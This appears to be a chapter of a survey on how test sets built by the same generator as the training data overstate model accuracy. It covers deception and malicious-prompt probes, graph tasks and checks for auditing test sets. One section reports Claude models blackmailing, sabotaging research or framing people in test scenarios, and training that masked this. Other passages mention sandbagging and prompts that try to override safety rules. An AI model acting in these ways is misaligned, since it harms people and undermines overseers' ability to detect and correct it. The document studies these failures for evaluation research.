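Han also kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the scoring list. When the rules could produce none of the markers on the list, median dialectness recovery was −54.8%, meaning that the model used those markers less than the base model did. When the rules could produce all of them, it was 84.8%. The −54.8% figure is unreliable because the denominator of the recovery formula, the difference between the real-data version and the base model, shrank to about a third of its size. But 95% of the lists with no markers the rules could produce gave a recovery between −191.4% and 9.5%, far below the range for lists with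 only markers the rules could produce.

The training rules and the withheld markers weren't perfectly separated. The scorer also counts words by their endings, and 239 of the 8,600 training examples (2.78%) contained an ending that could earn points. This leak should have raised the score on withheld markers, so it probably doesn't explain the fall. The two training sets shared only 66.2% of their source sentences, so other differences between them may have contributed. However, a second sample made without the withheld markers gave almost the same result, at 8.4%. Han ran no human evaluation, so the study doesn't show whether Korean speakers would find any of the writing natural.

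### Detectors of harmful prompts and lies

A dataset for testing safety tools works much like a generator because the team that builds it chooses the sources, the format and the definition of harm. A detector trained on part of the dataset can learn those choices along with what it is supposed to detect.

Three studies compared how well *probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, performed on held-out items from their training data and on items from elsewhere. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for deception, for high-stakes conversations and for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. *Audits Need Access,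 Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) covers lie detection in four language models.

All three use *AUROC*, the probability that a detector gives a random positive item a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Unlike precision, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of positives, so a change in that share can't explain a drop in AUROC.

| Study | Target | Held-out items from the training data | Other datasets or lie types |
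|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin | Malicious prompts | 0.997 | 0.912 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Deception (best probe) | 1.000 | 0.722 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | High stakes (best probe) | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Sycophancy (best probe) | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* | Lies (average) | 0.99 | 0.67 |

The fall in the first row means that the probability of ranking a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose almost thirtyfold, from 0.3% to 8.8%.

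Fomin got the lower figure by holding out each of 17 datasets in turn, training on all the others and testing on the one held out. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those 11 a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. The datasets are easy to recognise, since a separate classifier identified the right one for 96.6% of prompts.

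That can't be the only cause, because gaps also appeared on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Accuracy on one of them was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other items from it and 69.1% when it had not. On another, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (The two figures for each dataset come from somewhat different samples.) Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets hardly changed the results, so Fomin doesn't claim that those features caused the gap. The best of seven standard remedies gained only 0.7 points.

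The deception results show how much the format of the training data can matter. Bajwa and Poesio placed each of 306 true facts after an instruction describing the assistant as honest, and again after one describing it as deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each fact and let the probe read only the rest. These words were the same under both instructions, so the probe could only detect the effect of the instruction.

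One of their outside test sets has the same design, with identical answers after different background stories, and the best probe scored 0.992 on it. In the other set, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive answers use different words. The best score on that set was 0.706. An evaluator who used only the first set would have concluded that the probes transferred almost perfectly.

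These results come from a model with 8 billion parameters, and transfer may be better in larger ones. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model that scored 0.964 on the role-playing set. But probes on the four models in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, which have 24 to 72 billion parameters, still transferred badly. Those probes were trained on cases where an instruction told the model to lie. On cases where the model changed its answer under pressure in the conversation, the scores for two of the models fell to 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

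More training data often made transfer worse. The average score on new types of lie held steady up to about 560 training examples and then declined, while the score on the familiar type kept rising. Someone who watched only the familiar score would have kept collecting examples and ended up with a probe slightly worse at detecting other lies.

A probe can transfer poorly even when the model's internal activity contains the necessary information. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested deception probes on a dataset about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. A probe trained on other deception data scored 0.606, while one trained on sandbagging examples scored 0.869. The higher score shows that the information was present, but the first probe had learned a different pattern.

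Using several specialised detectors might help, though perhaps not enough. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) covers ten deception datasets. Even when the researchers matched each type of deception with its best probe, the average score was only 0.797. They chose the probes after seeing the results, so a real monitor would probably do worse. Factual errors may be easier to detect across datasets. The detector in *DRIFT* (2026) was trained on one set of questions at a time, and most of its scores on the other sets were between 0.72 and 0.88, even when its only input was the question.

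A detector can also lose points because its training and test data use different definitions of harm. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tested QwenGuard-7B, a model trained to flag images that break one specific safety policy. On UnsafeBench, a separate benchmark, it scored 43.6 out of 100, only slightly above the 41.7 scored by a general-purpose Qwen model without that training. It scored 74.2 on shocking images but 3.7 on spam, which many safety policies don't treat as a harm.

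Piao and colleagues also labelled one set of images under five policies, from very permissive to very strict, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. A detector that gives each image the same answer every time can't be right under all five policies, however well it recognises what is in the picture. An evaluator needs to check that two datasets define harm the same way before treating a low score on the second as a failure to generalise.

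### Training a model on cases like the test

The same problem arises when developers try to change how a model behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In the test scenarios, a model working as an agent has a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

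The researchers first trained the model on cases like the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Then they trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved properly. This only lowered the rate of misbehavior to 15%. Using responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation lowered it to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data lowered it to about 1%.

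The training made the problem look almost solved on this test, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training data.

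Another training set consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, so the AI itself has no chance to do anything wrong. Training on it improved the test score as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios had, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits.

The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, training on data unlike the test left the misbehaviour rate at 19%, close to where it had started.

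A rate of about 1% is therefore much stronger evidence about the model trained on advice than about the one trained on test-like scenarios, for which the test was close to a same-generator test set. The test was more independent of the advice, although the researchers had compared many training sets on it and could have favoured one that happened to suit it. The audits are better evidence about both models, but they also cover a limited set of situations, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests would detect.

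## When accuracy carries over to other distributions

Accuracy on a test set from the same generator as the training data can be a fair guide to accuracy on other data. Some models keep nearly all their accuracy on data from a different source, and researchers have sometimes closed a large gap between the two scores by changing the training data.

An evaluator might hope that the score, the ranking of models, or the procedure a model has learned carries over to a new distribution. If the score carries over, the model is about as accurate on the new distribution as on the old one. If the ranking carries over, the better of two models is still better, though both may have lost accuracy. If the procedure carries over, the steps that give the model its right answers also work on the new instances. A model can keep its score on one new distribution and still have a procedure that fails on another.

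### Connectivity and the length of routes

The two-layer transformers that failed on pairs of chains and cliques had trained on a billion random graphs, each shown only once. They were also large enough to have learned a correct method, which Ye and colleagues proved for a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output alongside the earlier ones instead of adding it to them.

The correct method keeps a list, for each point, of the points it can reach. Each list starts with only the point itself and its direct neighbours. Each layer then compares every pair of lists and, if two overlap, adds the contents of each to the other. When the lists reach m lines out, two points with overlapping lists can be up to 2m lines apart, and the other point's list extends m lines further. Each layer therefore triples the reach, from one line to three, then nine, then 27. A model with L layers can handle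 every graph in which the shortest route between any two connected points is at most 3^L lines long.

The researchers also proved that this limit is exact for simplified models with no negative weights if the graphs are large enough (23 points are enough for two layers). The limit also appeared in practice, even without the restriction on weights. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine lines apart and unreliable beyond that. The cut-off was 27 lines for a three-layer model and nine for a standard two-layer transformer.

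The ends of a ten-point chain are nine lines apart, and any two points in a clique are one line apart. Both distances were within the models' limit, so the failure must have come from what the models learned.

The analysis suggests that the model uses a shortcut, giving a pair of points a high score if both have many lines, without checking for a route between them. This works fairly well on random graphs, where points with many lines usually belong to the same large cluster. It fails on two separate ten-point cliques, because every point has nine lines but about half of all pairs have one point in each clique and so no route between them.

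Ye and colleagues showed that if renaming the points makes no difference to a simplified model, its weights split into a part that follows lines and a part that counts them. When two points are not connected, counting lines can produce a false positive, so training weakens the counting part. When two points are connected by a route longer than the model's limit, the line-following part can't detect the connection, so training can reduce the error only by strengthening the counting part. The balance between these two kinds of pair determines which part dominates.

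This suggested removing from the training data the graphs that the model could not solve properly. The researchers trained another standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with no shortest route longer than nine lines. Although its training distribution was narrower, this model generalised to pairs of chains and pairs of cliques. The change to the data was fairly small, since a count of the possible routes shows that at most about 18% of graphs from the original recipe contain a shortest route that long.

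In experiments with one-layer models on eight-point graphs, performance on pairs of chains depended heavily on the cut-off for route length in training. The limit for one layer is three lines. When training routes went up to that limit, the line-following part made up nearly 100% of the model's weights (measured by their squares), and the model did well on pairs of chains of length two and three. When the routes went up to only two lines, the model handled chains of length two but not three. When they went up to four, it struggled with both. A few graphs beyond the limit did little harm, since models stayed perfect on pairs of chains when the line-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

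A same-generator test might even give the wrong model the higher score here. The restricted model's method can't find routes longer than nine lines, while the original model can often correctly predict that they exist. The original could therefore score higher on ordinary random graphs, even though it fails on chains. Ye and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Their explanation is also incomplete. No shortest route in a 20-point graph is longer than 19 lines, so a three-layer model, with its limit of 27, could solve every training graph correctly and shouldn't need the shortcut. But the deeper models in the study also failed on chains and cliques. The researchers argue that a model also needs training graphs with routes as long as its limit, which 20-point graphs can't provide for three layers. However, two ten-point chains require a reach of only nine lines, and the training data includes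 routes of that length.

### Graph search and the range of lookahead

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (December 2024) addressed this problem by adding hard examples. The difficulty of finding the next point on a route depended on the lookahead, which is the length of the route to the goal or of the longest wrong branch from the start, whichever is shorter. If the goal is eight steps away but every wrong branch ends after three, the lookahead is three, because searching three steps is enough to rule out the wrong branches.

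The model trained on plain random graphs failed at a lookahead of five, while the one trained on balanced data, with lookaheads spread evenly from 1 to 20, did well on every test set. Both models had only six layers.

Spreading the difficulty evenly was not enough by itself. A third model trained on star-shaped graphs, in which several chains of equal length run outwards from the start. The researchers varied the number and length of the chains evenly, so this model also saw many examples with a large lookahead. It did reasonably well on the balanced test set but less well on plain random graphs. The balanced generator had further advantages, because it was designed to make simple cues useless and its graphs had more varied shapes.

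The researchers then limited the balanced training data to lookaheads of at most 12. The model could also handle lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger. The same architecture handled lookaheads up to 20 when its training data included them, so network size doesn't explain why it failed beyond 14. An evaluator who tested only lookaheads up to 12 would have seen an excellent score and had no way to predict where the model would start to fail.

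To see how the models worked, the researchers changed individual attention weights, which control how information moves between parts of the input, and recorded which changes affected the answer. They concluded that the model keeps a set of reachable points for each point and merges these sets from layer to layer, much like the correct method for connectivity. This is better evidence that the model learned a procedure than accuracy alone. But a fully general version of the procedure would have kept working past 14, so what the model learned seems to depend partly on the range of its training data.

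Even with good training data, models had more trouble learning to search as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting a model write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but it still struggled with large graphs. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result is only weak evidence about how well current language models search.

### Two generators of curves

The clearest case of a score carrying over is an image task. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) trained image classifiers to decide whether a curve crosses itself. They drew the curves with two generators. Taylor picks random coefficients for a polynomial-style formula, and SineNet traces the output of a small random neural network built from cosines. They confirmed that the generators produce different kinds of curve by training another classifier to tell them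 apart.

They trained one network on about 66 million pictures from each generator, without repeating any, and tested both networks on both kinds of curve. The figures in brackets are AUROC, where 1 is a perfect score:

| Trained on | Tested on Taylor | Tested on SineNet |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 98.95% (0.9994) | 97.59% (0.9962) |
| SineNet | 98.72% (0.9989) | 98.75% (0.9992) |

The network trained on SineNet curves was almost equally accurate on both kinds of curve. The Taylor network was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on SineNet curves than on Taylor curves, and it made nearly twice as many mistakes on SineNet curves as the SineNet network did. It still scored far above the 65.2% that a program would get on those curves by always answering "not crossing". Kindermans and Staats suggest that the SineNet network transferred better because its training curves were more varied or complex.

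The amount of data probably mattered as well. Accuracy on new SineNet curves rose from 89.35% with about 33,000 SineNet training pictures to 97.95% with about two million. The study doesn't report accuracy on Taylor curves for the networks trained on less data, so it can't show how much data the transfer required.

Both generators calculate 100 points along a curve, then use the same code to label the curve and draw it as a 60-by-60-pixel picture. A network that relied on some quirk of the drawing code could therefore do well on both test sets. The second test set checks whether the network can handle new shapes of curve, but it isn't fully independent of the first.

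The networks' mistakes are some evidence that they had learned to recognise crossings. Kindermans and Staats measured how far they had to move a curve's parameters before its correct label changed. By this measure, 53% of the misclassified SineNet curves were extremely close to having the other label, compared with 6% of all curves. Many of the mistakes were on crossings that a person would also find hard to see.

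The SineNet network's accuracy carried over to another generator's curves, but it fell from 98.75% to 12.86% when the researchers made tiny pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes, which created pictures that neither generator would produce. When they instead changed the curve's parameters, so that the original generator could still draw every picture, the most effective attack left accuracy at 94.8%.

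### Photographs collected a second time

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) repeated the collection of a widely used test set as closely as possible. The set contains tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and airplanes. They took about 2,000 new images from the same source, matched the search keywords behind the originals, followed the original labelling instructions and removed near-copies of existing images.

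All 30 models did worse on the new photographs. Standard networks that had scored about 93% on the original test set scored about 85%, and the best model fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Some models' error rates tripled. But the ranking changed very little. One network fell from seventh to eleventh, though less than a percentage point had separated those places on the original test.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, extended the experiment to ImageNet, with 10,000 new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. A simple formula predicted most models' new accuracy from the old one:

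new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

For CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69. A multiplier above 1 means that models differed more in accuracy on the new photographs than on the old ones. For example, the best model in the 2018 study led a standard network by 3.6 points on the old test and 7.8 on the new one. This is evidence that the drop in accuracy was not mainly caused by years of tuning models to the same test images. If it had been, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

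A more likely cause is that the new photographs were slightly harder. To build ImageNet, its creators had shown crowd workers grids of candidate photographs and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a class. Recht and colleagues repeated this step and built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using different selection rules:

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in accuracy |
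|---|---|---|
| Match the shares in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrong labels from all three sets, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first row and the last. Measured agreement among workers can't be the whole explanation. Workers selected photographs in the original test set slightly less often, at 71%, than those in the matched set, yet the models scored much lower on the matched set. Still, a seemingly minor collection rule could change a model's score by more than the difference between most of the models' scores.

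Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how the ranking can hold when the scores don't. Suppose each photograph has a difficulty τ and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

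With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills of 2 and 3 score 92.1% and 98.3%. If μ rises to 1, their scores fall to 76.0% and 92.1%, and the more skilled classifier's lead grows from about 6 points to 16. The researchers present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The model reduces each classifier's ability to a single number. That is plausible when the classifiers have similar strengths and the new test set is mainly harder, as with the photographs. It fails when the classifiers' strengths differ. On SimpleLogic, one network was trained on Rule-Priority puzzles and another on Label-Priority puzzles, and each beat the other on puzzles from its own generator. A ranking of models trained on different generators therefore can't be assumed to hold on other test distributions.

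### What the training data need

Difficult training examples improved the search models but pushed the two-layer connectivity models towards a shortcut, apparently because only the search models could solve those examples by a correct method. The search network could learn to look 20 steps ahead when it had enough examples, whereas the connectivity network had no correct way to find a route of ten lines. Training data therefore need enough examples near the hardest level the target requires, but few or none beyond what the network can solve correctly. If the target includes problems beyond that limit, the network has to change as well.

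The examples also need enough variety to make simple cues unreliable. Mixing generators, as Lample and Charton did for integration, can add some variety, and balancing the examples can weaken a particular cue, as it did for the number of rules in SimpleLogic. Neither method ensures that a model will learn a correct procedure.

A score that carries over to one new distribution is also evidence only about the ways in which that distribution differs from the original. The curve classifiers were tested on new shapes, but the shapes were drawn in the same way as before. The restricted connectivity model was tested on chains and cliques, but both were within its nine-line limit. On two separate chains of 12 points, its method would miss the connection between the ends of each chain, which are 11 lines apart.

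## Checks to run on a generated test set

An evaluator can find many of these problems before publishing a score. Some checks need only the test set and a few seconds of computing. Others need a second generator, extra training runs or a sample of real cases.

### Split the generator's materials first

This check has to come first because an evaluator can't do it once the data exist. The evaluator lists everything the generator draws on, including rewrite rules, question templates, word lists and any language model that writes or edits text. They randomly assign each item to training or scoring, then generate the two sets separately. If the model does much worse on the withheld materials, as in Han's dialect study, it has learned the generator's materials more than the task.

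A component shared by the training and test data is easy to overlook. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors of AI-written text in Kazakh, using separate prompt templates for the training and test data. In one test, a language model rewrote machine text to seem human, and the main detector still caught all of it. Ozaman thinks this is probably because the rewriting model had also written some of the training data.

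Splitting takes almost no computation, but it leaves less variety for training. It also can't remove patterns shared by both halves, such as the style of the person who wrote all the templates.

### Predict the labels without doing the task

A *partial-input baseline* is a model that sees too little of each item to do the task properly. It might get only the question without the picture, or only a few counts, such as the number of lines in a graph. The evaluator trains it on some items and scores it on others. If it scores well above the best constant answer, models may be able to answer the items without doing the task, and the concern is serious if it scores close to the full model.

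Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, check how well a model can answer questions about images and videos from the text alone. They split the test set into five parts, train a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been scored. On VSI-Bench, whose questions about videos of rooms mostly come from templates, training raised the model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 out of 100, partly because more than half of the counting questions have the answer 2. On MMMU, a set of knowledge-heavy questions not written from templates, the score hardly changed.

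The procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) using hand-picked counts takes seconds on an ordinary processor and also shows which counts matter. Related questions should stay in the same part. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a scene together, the forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

Training on ten thousand questions made with the benchmark's own templates raised a video model's score by 20.4 points when it could see the videos and by 18.8 points when it couldn't. The 20.4-point gain alone would have looked like better visual understanding.

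Sometimes the labels contain the cue. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines benchmarks that ask which step caused an AI agent to fail. On one set of runs, a rule using only a step's position could find up to 88% of the labelled steps. But in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures, and position was nearly useless for finding those confirmed steps.

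A low baseline score is weaker evidence than a high one. *SEA-NLI* (2026) is a benchmark in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models given only the second sentence scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the benchmark is robust against simple cues. But Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that would pass this check even though a model could get a perfect score by learning nine pairs of words. They put one code word in each sentence and chose the words so that neither revealed the label alone, but the pair always did.

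### Report accuracy by stratum

The evaluator chooses the strata before looking at the results, then reports the number of correct answers and total items in each. A large gap in accuracy between strata is a warning sign, and so is a ranking of models that changes with the mix of strata.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found both in AFTraj, another benchmark about where agents' runs go wrong. Some of its errors arose naturally, and the benchmark's makers injected the others. A simple classifier that reads one turn at a time, with no view of the rest of the run, tied with GPT-4.1:

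| | Injected errors found | Natural errors found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-turn classifier | 71 of 108 (65.7%) | 11 of 55 (20.0%) | 82 of 163 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 of 108 (48.1%) | 30 of 55 (54.5%) | 82 of 163 |

GPT-4.1 would have won if natural errors had made up a larger share of the test set. The top two methods on the benchmark would also swap places if the share of injected errors fell from 66.3% to below 63.0%. However, all the coding failures in AFTraj are injected and most of the failures in agentic tasks are natural, so part of the gap between results on injected and natural errors could come from the type of task.

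Reporting accuracy by stratum takes no extra model runs, but each stratum needs enough items. If a model's accuracy on a stratum is near 50%, a 95% interval of ±5 points requires about 385 items. The check also misses any flaw that doesn't correspond to the chosen strata.

### Change items in ways that keep or flip the label

A *contrast set* groups an item with slightly altered copies whose correct labels are known. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether A and B are connected in a graph, and they are in two separate parts. Adding a line within one part keeps the label, while adding a line between the parts flips it. The evaluator counts the groups in which the model gets every version right. A model that ignores whatever the edit changed gives the same answer to both items in a flipped pair, so its accuracy on these pairs is 50%, but it never gets a whole pair right.

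This check can show that the model uses a cue, whereas a partial-input baseline can show only that the cue exists. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) makes the same distinction.

Xu and Gao studied 311 failed runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The benchmark's makers had injected one error into each run, and in 310 of the runs the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step. Four language models fine-tuned on labels marking the faulty step found it at least 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which didn't change where the error was. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been fine-tuned on the labels, lost 4 and 9 points.

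The added text might have made the runs harder for some other reason, so the study includes as a control a classifier that reads each step separately and can't use the point where the reasoning stops as a cue. The classifier lost 9 points, which leaves at least 22 points of each fine-tuned model's drop attributable to the cue. The fine-tuned models rarely changed their answer to the new last step of reasoning, so an evaluator who only looked for answers that followed the cue would have missed the problem.

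Editing graphs or formulas takes little more than a short program, but when text is edited, people need to check that the label still holds. Xu and Gao reviewed 60 paraphrases in a related test and found that four had slightly changed the meaning. A contrast set covers only the changes that someone thought of, and the edits can introduce artifacts of their own.

### Enumerate the small instances

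The evaluator lists every instance up to the largest practical size, labels each with a reliable solver and runs the model on all of them. A clearly lower accuracy than on the same-generator test set is a warning sign, as is a lower accuracy than always giving the same answer would achieve. The result has no sampling error, and the evaluator can often find a likely cause by looking through the mistakes.

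The time this check takes rises steeply with size. If a model can label 10,000 graphs a second, labeling all the graphs on seven points takes three and a half minutes, eight points takes seven and a half hours, and nine points takes 80 days. Model counting can sometimes get the same totals for larger spaces. The check cannot detect failures that begin above the size limit. A drop in accuracy can also come from the small size itself, as may have happened with the two-condition database queries, so the evaluator should test small instances from the training generator too, if it can make them.

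### Write a second generator

A colleague who hasn't read the first generator's code is a good choice to write the second. The two generators should share only the definition of a correct answer. The evaluator then trains one model on each generator's output and tests both models on data from both generators. The results go into a *cross-generator table*, with a row for each training generator and a column for each test generator, like the table for symbolic integration.

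Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, did this for detectors of AI-made scientific figures. They used two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. These are the shares of generated figures that nine detectors recognised, on average:

| Trained on | Nano Banana figures | GPT figures |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana figures | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT figures | 26.1% | 87.5% |

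High scores on the diagonal and low ones elsewhere suggest that same-generator accuracy overstates performance on the full problem space. If a whole column is low, including the diagonal, that generator's items may be very hard or mislabelled. Here the detectors could learn to recognise either kind of figure, but much of what they learned about one didn't apply to the other.

The table also needs the false-positive rate, because detection rates alone can make a detector seem to transfer better than it does. After training on Nano Banana figures, the NPR detector recognised 98.9% of them and 87.7% of GPT figures, but it also flagged 34.2% of the genuine figures as generated.

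Deliberately sharing steps between generators can help locate a cause, though it makes the second test set less independent. Hu and colleagues gave the two image generators prompts from the same pipeline, so the choice of papers or topics can't easily explain the gap. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) varies one component at a time, with separate tables for seven language models, six prompts and four datasets. A full table for seven generators takes seven training runs and 49 tests.

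### Hold out one generator at a time

If the training data come from several generators, the evaluator can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each generator. A large drop in accuracy compared with a model trained on all of them is a warning sign. Data from the held-out generator must also not be used to choose settings. *MD-ProTector* (2026), for example, removes the whole held-out family of related language models from both the training and validation data.

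A model can pass a test that holds out one generator at a time and still fail on a new generator. Ozaman trained a detector on text from four language models. When each was left out of training in turn, the detector still caught at least 94.4% of the missing model's text. But a detector trained on all four caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, two models built for Kazakh. Both derive from Llama 3.1, a family absent from the detector's training data. They are also small models that Ozaman ran with different settings, so it isn't clear which difference lowered the detection rate.

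The size of the failure is uncertain too. The 47.1% is 40 of 85 passages, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 58% if the detector's threshold is treated as fixed. But Ozaman set the threshold using only 391 human passages, and accounting for that widens the interval to between 5% and 80%. The 94.4% is also uncertain because it comes from single training runs. In a closely related setup, three runs that differed only in their random seed produced detectors that caught between 32.4% and 99.7% of the text from the training generators.

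Some samples are too small to support a conclusion. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) tested a score for finding generated text in training data, using 12 clean and 12 generated documents per comparison and two random seeds. Holding out a family changed AUROC by between −0.080 and +0.031, but changing the seed moved it by 0.05 to 0.15. They acknowledge that the results can't distinguish a real effect from noise.

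Which detector performs better can also depend on the held-out generator. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compares two detectors on text from language models that neither was trained on. One missed little text from DeepSeek and Gemini but failed on GPT-5.2. The other did well on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but missed a lot of Gemini's text. An evaluator should therefore report results for each held-out generator separately, with several training runs for each.

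### Compare the test items with real ones

A *classifier two-sample test* checks whether two sets of items could have come from the same distribution. It needs a sample of real task items but not their labels. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set it out in five steps:

1. Mix equal numbers of generated and real items, and mark each with its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
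3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the items set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two sources are identical, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out items is approximately normally distributed with mean ½ and variance 1/(4n). With 200 held-out items, accuracy would exceed 55.8% by chance only about 5% of the time, so a higher score suggests that the sources differ. The items the classifier places most confidently then show how they differ.

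Passing the test means little when the sample is small. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test with 200 items detects the difference 89% of the time if the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, but only 41% of the time if it is 55%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that the method is poorly suited to small datasets because some of the items must be used to train the classifier.

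Trivial differences can also trigger the warning. In Ozaman's data, 41.7% of the texts from one language model contained a non-breaking hyphen that appeared in none of the human texts. A classifier could identify many of that model's texts by this character alone, so the evaluator should standardise the formatting of both samples first.

The test also works on items that include a label. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) compares two sets of input-label pairs. One set has real inputs with their true labels, and the other has the same kind of input with labels drawn from a model's predicted probabilities. If another classifier can tell the two sets apart, the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere.

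### Whether these comparisons prove anything

Someone has to write the second generator too, so it will have gaps and regularities of its own. Collections of real data also have them. Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, noticed that the genuine photographs in an existing test set were fairly old, often too bright and mostly of outdoor and street scenes. A detector could score well on that set by recognising that kind of photograph, so they built a new set from more varied ones.

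How much it matters if a second test set is unrepresentative depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that a model has learned a correct method, failures on valid, correctly labelled instances count against it, however unusual those instances are. If the claim is that the model will be right 95% of the time in use, a low score on an unrepresentative second test set neither confirms nor refutes it. Good scores on both sets still don't rule out failures on instances that neither generator produces.

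Two distributions can differ without any effect on accuracy, as Kindermans and Staats showed with their curve classifiers. *LLMTrace* (2025) reports that leaving out a family of language models lowered a text detector's F1 score by less than 1.5 points. So a two-sample test that detects a difference is a reason to measure accuracy on real items, but it doesn't show that accuracy is lower.

A classifier used to tell real items from generated ones can also miss a difference that matters. Suppose 1% of real items are of a kind that the generator never makes, and the generator is otherwise perfect. The best possible classifier would identify an item's source correctly only 50.5% of the time, and a test with 200 held-out items would detect the difference about 7% of the time, barely more often than it would give a false alarm. But a model that failed on every item of the missing kind could score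 99.9% on the generated test set and have a true accuracy of 98.9%, which means eleven times as many errors.

### An audit of a connectivity test set

Suppose an evaluator receives 10,000 test graphs and a model that labels 99.5% of them correctly. Each graph has 20 points, two of which are marked A and B. One generator made both the test graphs and the training data. For half the graphs, it lays down a route of one to five lines from A to B, then joins each remaining pair of points with a probability of 20%. For the other half, it splits the points into two groups of ten, with A in one and B in the other, and joins each pair within a group with the same probability.

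Suppose also that the model answers "connected" if there is a route of one or two lines from A to B, or if the graph has at least 28 lines. The evaluator doesn't know the model follows this rule. The counts below are what we would expect from it.

**Surface counts.** The evaluator tries to predict the labels from the number of lines. Connected graphs in this set have about 40 lines on average and unconnected ones about 18, so a cut-off at 28 labels 99.2% of them correctly, nearly matching the model's 99.5%.

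**Strata.** The evaluator groups the connected graphs by the length of the shortest route. The model is right on all 1,800 graphs with a direct line, all 2,400 with a route of two lines and 792 of the 800 with longer routes. It is also right on 4,958 of the 5,000 unconnected graphs. This check finds few errors because even the graphs with long routes nearly always have at least 28 lines.

**Edits.** The evaluator takes 1,000 unconnected graphs that the model labelled correctly and adds lines within the two groups until each graph has 35 lines. A and B are still unconnected, but the model now answers "connected" every time. The evaluator then returns to the original graphs and joins a point two lines from A to a point two lines from B, which creates a five-line route between A and B. The model still answers "not connected" about 99% of the time.

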